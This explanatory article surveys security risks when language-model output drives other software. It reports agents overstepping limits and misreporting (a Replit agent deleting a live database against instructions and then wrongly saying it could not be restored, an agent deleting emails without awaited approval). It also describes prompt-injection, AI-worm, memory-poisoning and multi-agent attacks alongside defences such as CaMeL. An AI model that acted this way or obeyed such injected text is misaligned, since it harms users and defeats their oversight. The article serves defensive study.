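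A flaw in a framework matters only if applications expose it, so the LLMSmith study also tested attacks on 51 applications that seemed likely to be affected. The attacks succeeded on 17, running code on 16 and injecting a database query into the other. The study selected applications that looked vulnerable, so the one-in-three success rate is not an estimate for applications in general. Many apparent vulnerabilities were not exploitable in practice, since isolation, network restrictions or the model's unpredictability could defeat an attack.

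Some of the early protection was very weak. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* examined a LangChain tool that passed Python code through a function named "sanitize" before running it. The function removed spaces, backticks and the word "python" from around the code. This cleaned up the model's formatting so the code would run, but did nothing to make it safe.

Ma and colleagues cite a later example of this pattern, a 2025 flaw in the Langroid framework. An agent wrote a plan for searching a table, and one field of the plan contained a calculation. The software ran that field as code, so an attacker who influenced the plan could take control of the machine. A developer reviewing the software could easily have mistaken the field for ordinary data.

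Escaping can't solve the problem when running code is the purpose of the product. Developers instead run the code in a sandbox with no access to private files or the network. Liu and colleagues objected that sandboxes were often too large for a small application and could break features that needed wider access. Some applications can use a narrower tool instead of a general programming language, such as a calculator if they only do arithmetic.

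A parser, which reads structured text and works out its parts, can also be a sink. Ma and colleagues list a 2025 flaw in the component of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, that parses a model's requests to use tools. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed another case using XML, a format for structured documents. An XML document can contain an instruction to load another file and insert its contents. A chatbot that prepares XML for an old office system might copy such an instruction from a user's message, and an unsafe parser would then load a private file. Developers normally prevent this by turning off the loading of outside files, a feature few systems need.

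### Tools that run commands

Many agents now connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an application to offer tools to a model. An MCP server receives the model's request, carries it out and returns the result. If the server puts text from the request into a shell command, the shell may run part of that text as a second command.

The security company Snyk found this flaw in aws-mcp-server, an open-source tool that lets an assistant manage a customer's Amazon cloud services. The server was meant to run only Amazon's command-line program, but the shell also ran a command added to the end of a request. GCVE (2025) dates the public record to 28 May 2025 and lists versions before 1.3.0 as affected. NVD's *CVE-2025-5277 Detail* gives Snyk's severity score as 9.4, which is critical.

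Such a server often runs on a developer's own computer, where an outsider can't reach it directly. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) showed that an outsider could reach it through prompt injection. In the scenario that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian retell, an attacker puts instructions into a file in a code repository. A programmer later shows the file to her coding assistant and asks it to list her cloud storage. The assistant makes the request with the attacker's command attached, and the server runs both. The command runs with all the server's privileges, which may include access to the company's cloud account.

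As with Ms O'Brien's name in a shell, the fix is to start the intended program directly and pass each argument separately. Allowing only listed programs and options reduces the danger further. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) studies adding security guidance to the tool description that the model reads. This may lead to fewer dangerous requests, but the faulty server would still run any that got through.

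Coding agents present a harder problem because their users want them to run commands. In August 2025 Rehberger published a daily report on prompt injection in such products. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) records that by the middle of the month the series had covered Cursor, Devin, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google Jules, among others. Passing arguments separately stops one command from hiding inside another, but it doesn't protect against an agent that issues the wrong command outright. That calls for a sandbox, limited permissions or a person's approval.

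Tools can also do harm by using too much memory, storage or computing time. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* tested 20 widely used open-source agents with requests designed to cause this, and found 36 flaws in 16 of them. The requests were in ordinary language, and each might be acceptable on its own. The usual protection is a fixed limit on each resource.

### Terminal control codes

Programmers often use models in a terminal, the text window in which they type commands. A terminal displays most characters but treats some sequences, called ANSI escape codes, as instructions to change a colour, move the cursor or clear the screen. The name is confusing because escaping is the defence against these codes.

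In 2024 Leon Derczynski described how language models can output the invisible character that begins a terminal control code. Rehberger then demonstrated the effects in Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa*, using a small program he wrote to summarise files and print the model's answer. A hostile file or web page could make the model output codes that clear the screen, hide part of the answer or place text on the user's clipboard. In some terminals, pasting that text would run it as a command. The codes could also create a link containing private data, and a weakness in Apple's terminal allowed data to leave in a network lookup without a click. Because Rehberger wrote the vulnerable program himself, the work doesn't show how many commercial products had the flaw.

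A program can protect the terminal by printing control characters in a visible form, or removing them, before the terminal receives them. According to the source code in Docs.rs' *atomcode-tuix 4.23.1*, AtomCode, a coding agent for the terminal, strips the codes that could move the cursor, alter the clipboard or create links, and keeps tabs and line breaks. Few programs need a model to control the terminal directly, so most lose almost nothing by adding this protection.

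### Damage without an attacker

All of these attacks depend on someone who wants to cause harm. A model can also send dangerous text to software by mistake, and the software will still act on it.

When a model writes a program, it often includes packages, which are pieces of ready-made code that the programmer's computer downloads from a public registry. Sometimes the model names a package that does not exist. *We Have a Package for You!*, which Spracklen and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025, measured how often this happened in 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code written by 16 models. At least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models were invented, as were 21.7% of those named by open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

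While the name of an invented package is unregistered, trying to install it only causes an error message. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can publish malicious code under an invented one. The attack is practical because models often repeat the names they invent. Spracklen and colleagues took a sample of prompts that had produced invented names and reran each one ten times, and 43% of the names came up every time. An attacker can therefore find likely names by asking a model ordinary programming questions, without contacting the victim.

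The models in the study are now old, so its percentages don't describe current ones. But the consequences of each mistake have become more serious, because an agent may install and run an unfamiliar package within seconds, while a programmer might look it up first. Checking that the package exists doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. Companies can avoid the danger by letting agents install only packages from an approved list.

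Agents have also destroyed data with valid commands. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, which would limit the damage from the same mistaken command to test data.

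In the same month, a user of Google's Gemini CLI, an agent for the terminal, asked it to move his files into a new folder. By his account, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked. When the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file to the folder's intended name. Each file therefore replaced the one before it, and only the last survived. A filter for dangerous commands would probably have allowed a command to move a file. Checking that the folder existed would have prevented the loss, and a backup would have let the user recover his files.

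Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that in a similar accident in February 2026, her OpenClaw agent started deleting emails although she had told it to wait for her approval. She believed the agent had lost this instruction when it shortened its record of a long session. These reports come from the people affected and don't establish how often such accidents happen. But they show why an approval rule is safer in the software that does the deleting than in the model's instructions, where it can be lost.

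### Other models as the receiving software

A database's fixed grammar guarantees that a doubled apostrophe is read as data, but language models have no equivalent rule for sentences. Developers can mark outside text and train the model to treat it as data. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in that text, but it could still follow them.

The problem can spread when several models work together, since one model's output becomes another's input. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024) with email assistants they had built. A hostile email made an assistant copy the email's instructions into its reply. The assistant that received the reply then did the same, so the instructions spread from mailbox to mailbox like a computer worm.

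Later in 2024 Lee and Tiwari showed a similar effect among agents working on a shared task, and called it "prompt infection". According to *SHIELDA*, the copied instructions could take over the task, spread false information or steal data. As a countermeasure, Lee and Tiwari proposed tagging text that came from another agent, so that the next model would know its origin. But the tag is also just text in the input, and the model may still follow the instructions beside it.

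Combining agents that have different powers creates a further risk. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov tested systems in which a coordinating model assigns work to specialised agents, such as one that reads web pages or files and another that runs code. The user made an innocent request that involved a hostile page or file. The reading agent could not run code, but its report could lead the coordinator to pass the attacker's code to the agent that could. With GPT-4o, attacks through web pages ran the code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the coordinating software.

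The attacks sometimes worked even when the individual agents refused harmful actions or resisted injection on their own. The agent that ran the code received the request from the coordinator, whose instructions it was supposed to follow. This is another case of the confused deputy, in which the attack exploits the trust between agents instead of a user's login. Testing each agent separately would miss the weakness. The tests used a model that is now obsolete, and newer models may do better, but the coordinating software still has to control which reports may lead to which actions.

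Bad behaviour can also spread without injected instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, November 2026) found that agents copy a teammate who gets away with cheating.

### Poisoned memory

Many assistants keep notes from one conversation to use in the next, such as a user's job or preferred writing style. An attacker who can write to these notes through a malicious web page or email can influence a conversation weeks later, after the page or email is gone.

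In September 2024, Rehberger showed that a web page could make ChatGPT save an instruction in its memory. In later conversations, ChatGPT followed the instruction and sent the user's messages to his server through an image address. OpenAI stopped the theft by closing the route through which messages left the Mac application, but this did not by itself prevent a web page from adding to the memory.

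An attacker may need to poison very little of the material an agent consults. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen and colleagues attacked three kinds of agent that looked up past examples before acting, including one that answered questions about medical records. They altered less than 0.1% of the stored examples and succeeded in at least 80% of attempts on average. Ordinary requests worked almost as well as before, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack. The attack assumes that someone can alter the stored examples, which is much easier when an agent automatically saves material from emails and web pages.

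Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed a case in which a malicious web page uses the victim's logged-in browser to save a note with a false payment address to an assistant's memory. When the user later asks where to send a payment, the assistant supplies the attacker's address. A filter that looks for injected instructions would miss this note because it contains only a false statement.

By 2026 companies were using the technique to market themselves to real users. In February Microsoft reported more than 50 prompts from 31 companies, many of them behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a request that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source, so that it would recommend the company in later conversations. Whether this changed many recommendations is unclear.

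Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application check where a request to save a memory came from and ask the user to confirm important changes. They also recommend that it record the origin of each memory, so that it can distinguish what the user approved from what an agent found on a web page. For a payment, the application can ignore the memory and take the address from a verified record.

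## The view that the receiving system must treat model output as untrusted

An application that takes a payment address from a verified record will pay the right person even if an attacker has manipulated its model's output. Many security engineers want developers to build every product so that the receiving software stays safe when an attacker controls the model's output, which they expect to happen from time to time.

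OWASP tells developers to "treat the model as any other user". A careful website never runs a visitor's text as a command, however trustworthy the visitor seems, and OWASP wants programs to check a model's text in the same way. It calls this a zero-trust approach, meaning that a program checks every request, even those from other parts of the same product.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a language model as an "inherently confusable" deputy. He wants designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, which do not use a language model and always treat the same input the same way. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian support this view by finding that the model usually does not create the underlying flaw. If they are right, a company that switches to a better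 model must still repair the faulty component.

### Why the check belongs in the receiver

A model that writes "O'Brien" may have no information about whether the name will go into a letter, a database query or a shell command. The receiving program has a fixed grammar, and its developers know which characters are special there. OWASP's *Encode and Escape Data* therefore advises developers to encode text just before passing it to the target system. Anyone who checks the text earlier has to guess what will be dangerous later. MITRE's *CWE-116*, an entry in the standard catalogue of software flaws, shows why deleting suspicious characters is a poor substitute for encoding. Deleting the apostrophe from O'Reilly might reduce the risk of injection, but the database would record the wrong name.

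For most kinds of receiving software, the remedy predates language models and works when people use it. David C recalls that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and that a decade of breaches then led to better default settings. The flaw is now rare in websites. He tells this history as a warning, because companies are adding models to their products as quickly as they once added databases, often with as little protection.

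A fixed rule also gives the same result however persuasive the attacker is. In one version of Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's test application, the developer's prompt listed the web addresses that the model could request. One of their attacks planted a customer review that falsely announced an addition to the list. The review might mislead a model, but it would not affect ordinary code that compares each address with the real list, because that code would not read the review.

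Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that even a detector that catches 99% of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Fixed rules can have gaps too, as EchoLeak showed. But developers can find a gap by reading the rule, and once they close it, rewording the attack will not reopen it.

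The argument is weakest when the receiving program is itself a language model, because developers have no equivalent of a parameterised query for language models. David C thinks there may never be one, because a model only predicts the next token, or piece of text, from everything before it. He recommends limiting what a manipulated model can do. Designers should assume that an attacker can directly use every tool available to the model, and ask how bad the result would be. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the product may be a poor use of a language model.

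He does not dismiss measures that make a model harder to deceive, such as marking outside text as data. He also recommends logging failed tool requests, since an attacker will probably need several attempts. But he warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

### Escaping by context

Where developers can't use a parameterised query or a similar method, OWASP's *5.3.5 Context-specific output encoding is used* requires escaping suited to the context. One piece of text may need several kinds of escaping.

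Suppose a chatbot's answer includes a link that searches a company's website for the customer "O'Brien & Sons". An ampersand separates search fields in a web address, so the website would search only for "O'Brien" unless the application writes the ampersand as `%26`. The application then encodes the whole address again for the HTML attribute that holds it, because different characters are special there. It has to encode in this order because the browser decodes the HTML first and then interprets the address. If a script on the page also uses the name, the application has to encode the original name separately for JavaScript. OWASP's *5.3.1 Output encoding is relevant for the interpreter and context required* lists different encoders for each of these places, as well as for email and the headers of web requests.

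A placeholder in a database query can't stand for the name of a column. If a customer asks a chatbot to sort her orders by price, the model can choose from a short list, such as "price" or "date", and the application can select a query that the developer wrote in advance for that choice. The model then influences the query without writing any SQL.

Escaping can't stop an agent from sending a private file to a stranger, because that request may be well formed. Preventing it requires limits on what the agent can do.

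### Removing one of the three conditions for data theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) advises people never to combine private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out in one agent. He calls these three conditions, which were behind the chatbot image leaks, the lethal trifecta.

Which condition the developer should remove depends on the agent's job. An agent that researches products on the open web can usually work without the user's files. An agent that answers questions about payroll can work entirely from records written by the company's own staff. For an email assistant, the developer has to block the ways data can leave by disabling outside images, active links and web requests.

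ReLeak showed that it is hard to be sure every route out is closed. Vendors usually close a route once researchers report it, but nobody does this for users who connect tools from different makers, which the Model Context Protocol makes easy. Sometimes one tool is enough for an attack, as with GitHub's MCP server, which could read public comments written by anyone, open private code, and publish proposed changes.

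The rule protects only against data theft. Text from an outsider can still lead an agent that cannot send data out to delete files, if the agent has permission to delete them.

### Lowering a model's privileges when it reads outside text

David C recommends the broader rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

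Suppose an assistant can search its user's files and send emails in her name. A stranger can do neither, so the assistant should lose both powers when it opens the stranger's message. It could still summarise the message for the user. The stranger would gain nothing by deceiving it, because a confused deputy is useful to an attacker only if it has powers the attacker lacks. The application should not restore the powers while the message remains in the model's input, so it would have to start the next task with a fresh input. If the assistant reads text from several people, a cautious application would allow only what all of them could do.

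The rule is easy to understand but prevents some ordinary work. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to answer an email with information from her other recent emails. Under the rule, once the assistant had read the sender's question, it could no longer search her mailbox for the answer, because the sender has no right to search it.

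### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at ETH Zurich, Google, IBM and other organisations looked for designs that allow more of this work, and described six patterns. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They count the agent's answer as a possible source of harm.

| Pattern | How it works | What can still go wrong |
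|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | The model chooses the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the sequence of tool requests before reading outside text | Hostile text changes the values in those requests |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A hostile document receives the wrong answer |
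| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | The reading model returns a false value |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before the application handles outside text | Hostile text changes the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The request has already influenced the choice of action |

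The map-reduce pattern suits an agent that looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. In a simple design, one hostile file could contain instructions for the agent to collect other files and send them to an attacker. With map-reduce, the model that reads the file can only output whether the file is an invoice. At most, the attacker can get a false invoice forwarded, which a convincing fake would achieve anyway.

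A fixed plan can offer less protection than it seems to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that tidies a user's files and commits to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Hostile text could still lead the assistant to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive, even though both commands look harmless. The researchers prefer a design in which a separate model assigns each file to a category from a fixed list, and the part of the system that moves files never reads their contents.

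Protection also reduces usefulness when the data is in a database. If a model writes a query and ordinary code processes the rows, text hidden in a record can't influence the model. But the model also doesn't see the result, so it can't try another query if the first one doesn't answer the question.

### How CaMeL handles an email

CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", is the most fully developed of these designs. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It extends the dual LLM pattern that Willison proposed in April 2023 and corrects a flaw in it. Willison calls CaMeL the first protection against prompt injection he has seen whose creators claim strong guarantees.

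One example from the CaMeL paper concerns a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. A planning model turns the request into a short program, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
address = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
title = ask_reader("the document Bob requested", notes)
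document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The planning model writes the program from the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It does this before the application opens the notes, and it never receives their contents. The program is in a restricted form of Python, a language that models write well. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program one line at a time.

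When the interpreter fetches the notes, it attaches labels that record where each value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). It then gives the notes to a second model, the reading model, and asks for Bob's email address. The reading model has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only an answer in the form of an email address.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes. An instruction to forward the user's inbox would have no effect, because the program has no such step and the reading model can't add one. But the attacker could replace Bob's address with their own, and the reading model would return it. With the dual LLM pattern alone, the application would then send the document to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues identified this flaw in Willison's design.

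CaMeL can stop the email because labels follow each value through the program. The address came from the notes, and its label records that source. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or refuses the action after checking its values and their labels. A suitable policy would require the recipient to have permission to read the document. The attacker doesn't have permission, so the interpreter blocks the email or requires the user's approval. If the address is Bob's and he already has access to the document, the interpreter sends the email without requiring approval.

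The division of work can also protect privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small reading model on the user's computer may be enough. The company that runs the planning model would then never receive the notes.

### What the labels can miss

A value can reveal private information without containing any of it. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an email mentions a merger. Anyone who learns that the final value is "no" also learns that the email doesn't mention a merger, although the program copied nothing from it.

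*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL can fail to label such a variable when the program skips the step that would have changed it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses formal definitions and similarly finds that labels that track data but not the program's choices are not enough for every plan. That paper did not model CaMeL's strict mode, which is designed to label those choices as well. *The LLMbda Calculus* also objects that CaMeL has no soundness theorem, a mathematical proof that its labels catch every flow of information. CaMeL's designers called such formal work a "crucial direction".

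These gaps weaken the protection of data more than the protection of the plan. Hostile text still can't add a step to the program.

### How many tasks agents complete under CaMeL

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat, with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in its test, the best result in the comparison, but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The study's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to the test, so CaMeL may do better with a different adaptation.

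Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured CaMeL's effect on performance more directly by running the same models with and without it on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent assigns work to four others. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the average reduction was 13.4 points.

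Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its whole program before any tool returned a result. A CaMeL agent can't add steps to that program in response to a result, as an ordinary agent can. The researchers also had to describe the format of every tool's output, because the planning model would otherwise have had to predict it. They ran CaMeL without any data policies, so their figures reflect only the effect of a fixed plan. Policies would probably cause further refusals.

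The loss was smaller for stronger models, which suggests that it will shrink as models get better at planning, although the trend was not perfectly regular.

### Agents that pass work to one another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its guarantee can fail when protected agents work together. They built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one searched a database and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers hid an instruction in the database to email the same information to an outsider.

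The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary and its hidden instruction in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model added a step that sent the email. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because outside text becomes trusted just by passing from one agent to another. They also proved that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask, any such hierarchy with two or more agents and one untrusted tool can fail this way.

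Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent one input for instructions to the planning model and another for data that the planning model never receives. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and labels stay attached to the data when it moves between agents. On the maintenance tasks, performance was an average of 3.2 percentage points lower than with CaMeL running in each agent.

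To test security, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

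Every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents used boundary laundering. The benefit is largest for the older models, and the test can't show any for GPT-5.5, because that model resisted every attack without help. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 might still fail against stronger attacks designed for it. Multi-CaMeL's protection comes from the interpreter, so it should not depend on how an attacker words the instruction.

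A similar problem arises when one agent stores a result and uses it in a later task. *SPA* (2026) extends the method to such agents by keeping labels on stored results, so outside text remains untrusted when the agent reuses it.

### Tasks that no one can plan in advance

Critics object that these designs suit routine work better than the open-ended tasks people want agents for. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested this with 60 tasks that took an average of 7.1 steps. Every task required the agent to change its plan and to use helpful instructions written by someone other than the user. Agents protected by CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks than of simpler ones.

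Better planning models will not fully solve this. A user might ask an agent to install a program by following the instructions on its website. CaMeL keeps the website's text from the planning model, so the model can't plan the installation steps unless it already knows them. Software can't tell from the labels alone whether an outsider's instruction is one the user wanted followed.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen present a similar difficulty, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with branches for many possible situations, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo. The approach proved feasible, but the agents retained at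 most 57% of the performance of leading models without the protection.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept the objection. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents with narrower jobs. This is sound advice for a bank's chatbot, which has a few known tasks, but it helps less with coding agents and personal assistants, which people use because they can do many kinds of tasks.

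### Who writes the policies

CaMeL enforces policies, but people have to write them and keep them up to date. The policies must specify who may receive each kind of document and which actions need approval. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits that he still struggles with the permission settings of Amazon's cloud services, and he doubts that ordinary users will do better.

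Asking the user for approval in every doubtful case creates another danger. People who approve dozens of harmless emails may stop reading the requests and then approve a harmful one. A strict policy produces more requests, so it can protect the user less.

Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT addresses part of the problem by checking the whole plan before the agent uses any tool. For example, a security team may require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only at that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT detects it before the agent starts and gives the planning model the sequence of steps that breaks the rule, so the model can repair the plan. It can also translate requirements from plain English into formal rules. The method sometimes rejects safe plans because it simplifies loops, and a person still has to decide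 what to require.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that system controls are worthwhile even if a person or a model still has to make some decisions, because the controls make those decisions narrower. It is easier to judge whether a certain file should go to a certain address than to judge whether a long web page contains a trick.

### Permitted actions with wrong contents

A fixed plan and a sensible policy can still produce a harmful result. In the email to Bob, an attacker who can edit the notes could change only the name of the document and leave Bob's address as it is. If Bob is allowed to read the substituted document, the policy permits the email, and he receives the wrong file. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry can change the content of that email, though not its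 recipient.

False information can also affect which part of a plan runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice may lead the reading model to report a cookie notice. The program then clicks on the advertisement, even though every step it follows was in the approved plan. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm the first one's report. Both checks make deception harder, but neither rules it out.

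An application can check a refund against the customer's order, but it has no similar record to check a summary against. If the user asks what a long email says, a policy can control who receives the summary, but the summary's accuracy depends on the model that reads the email, which is the part of the system exposed to the attacker's text.

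## The view that the model should be trained not to produce harmful output

When a model summarizes a deceptive email, only the model can keep the summary from being misleading. Some developers apply the same reasoning to dangerous output in general, and want to train the model not to write destructive commands or image addresses that leak data, whatever the receiving software would do with them.

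### Three meanings of the model's job

Suppose a company's assistant writes a database command that deletes every customer record. The model may have followed an instruction hidden in a document. It may have been trying to delete one customer's record and left out the condition that limits the command to that record. Or it may have chosen to do harm, because it was pursuing a goal of its own or had agreed to help a user who wanted revenge on the company. The database receives the same command in each case, but the developer must correct a different fault.

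People who call safe output "the model's job" can mean that the model should not follow instructions in the content it reads, that it should produce output that suits the software receiving it, or that it should not deliberately cause harm. Avoiding deliberate harm is a matter of alignment, which means making a model pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Producing suitable output is mostly a matter of skill, since a well-aligned model can still overlook one of the receiving software's requirements.

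Sources differ on whether alignment covers injected instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) uses "alignment tuning" for training that discourages hateful speech, violence and dangerous topics, and treats prompt injection as a separate problem. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses the idea of alignment more broadly. Its examples of "misaligned goals" include a model that follows instructions hidden in a website and one that deletes all the user's files when asked to clean up a desktop. It has separate categories for execution errors and for harmful requests from users.

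"Robustness" is the clearer word for resistance to injected instructions. An honest employee can fall for a forged invoice without being disloyal. Similarly, evidence that a model has good values doesn't show that it can recognise a trick. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the character and behaviour it wants from its models, makes a similar distinction. It attributes most foreseeable failures to harmful values, to limited knowledge (including knowledge of where the model is working), or to a lack of the wisdom to act well on its values and knowledge.

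### The case for training

A receiving program can check a request's form and permissions, but it usually has no information about what the user wanted. Hines and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars, which is harmless when the user types it but an attack when it arrives in a document. CaMeL's labels could distinguish the two by origin, but they can't identify which outside instructions the user wants followed, such as a website's installation directions. A model that understands the task can follow those directions and ignore an unrelated demand for the user's passwords.

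Private data raises the same difficulty. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user gives her income and social security number and asks whether she qualifies for a tax credit. The model finds a page that recommends checking eligibility instantly at a web address containing both numbers. OpenAI wants the model to keep looking and direct her to official resources. A filter could recognise a social security number, but it has no pattern for a planned merger or a medical worry that the user mentioned earlier.

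Some companies place a separate classifier between the agent and the outside world to detect hostile text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that well-developed attacks usually get past such classifiers, because recognising them has become as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. The agent has more of that context, including the user's request and the results of its earlier steps.

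The argument is especially strong for open-ended agents. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents are expected to fill in details their instructions leave out. A browser agent has to follow links that nobody has listed in advance, and a coding agent has to write commands for a project the agent's developers have never seen. An allow-list short enough for a person to review would block much of this work.

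Another argument for training is that only a few companies train the leading models, while anyone who can program can build an application on one. A model trained not to produce harmful output can protect every application that uses it, including those whose developers have never heard of prompt injection.

OpenAI offers some evidence that training works. In March 2026 it reported that most attacks it sees against ChatGPT try to make the assistant send secret information from a conversation to an outsider. Most of the attempts that it knows of fail "because our safety training causes the agent to refuse". OpenAI is well placed to observe this, but it gives no figures and would not know about attacks that succeeded unnoticed. It also describes an attack email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked in half of the tests. The email read like routine correspondence about a company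 restructuring, and OpenAI finds that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble this kind of fraud.

### Training on ranked instructions

Chat products label the messages they send to a model. System messages contain the application developer's instructions, user messages contain the user's requests, and tool outputs contain what a search or other tool returned. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models were vulnerable because they often gave all three the same priority. They compared this to a computer that runs every program with full control of the machine. They proposed training models to rank system messages above user messages, and both above tool outputs.

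The researchers called a lower-ranked instruction "aligned" if it served the same goals as the instructions above it. For example, a chatbot that sells cars should comply when a customer asks it to speak Spanish, but not when he orders it to sell him a car for a dollar. They used a separate term, "robustness", for the model's resistance to attack.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training a model to follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones. For aligned instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen them. To produce attacks on web browsing, they rewarded a second model whenever it confused the first by inserting instructions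 into search results. They then trained the first model to give its original answer despite the insertion.

This training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract its system message by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of known attacks. The model also sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo is obsolete, so these figures matter mainly as early evidence for the method.

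Wallace and colleagues assumed that a model should ignore every instruction it found while browsing or using a tool. This works when the model is looking up last night's basketball score, but it would prevent an agent from following installation directions. Their hierarchy also has only three ranks, which is few for a modern product. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five ranks and increases the training penalty with the seriousness of the violation, so obeying a web page over a platform's safety rule is penalised more than a minor violation between neighbouring ranks.

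### Marking untrusted text

An application can also mark an outsider's text to help the model recognise it. Marking requires no new training, but it works only if the model's existing training leads it to respect the mark. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft call the method spotlighting and tested three versions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, so the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding rewrites the text in a standard code that the model can decode. In each version, the system message explains the mark and tells the model not to obey any instructions in the marked text.

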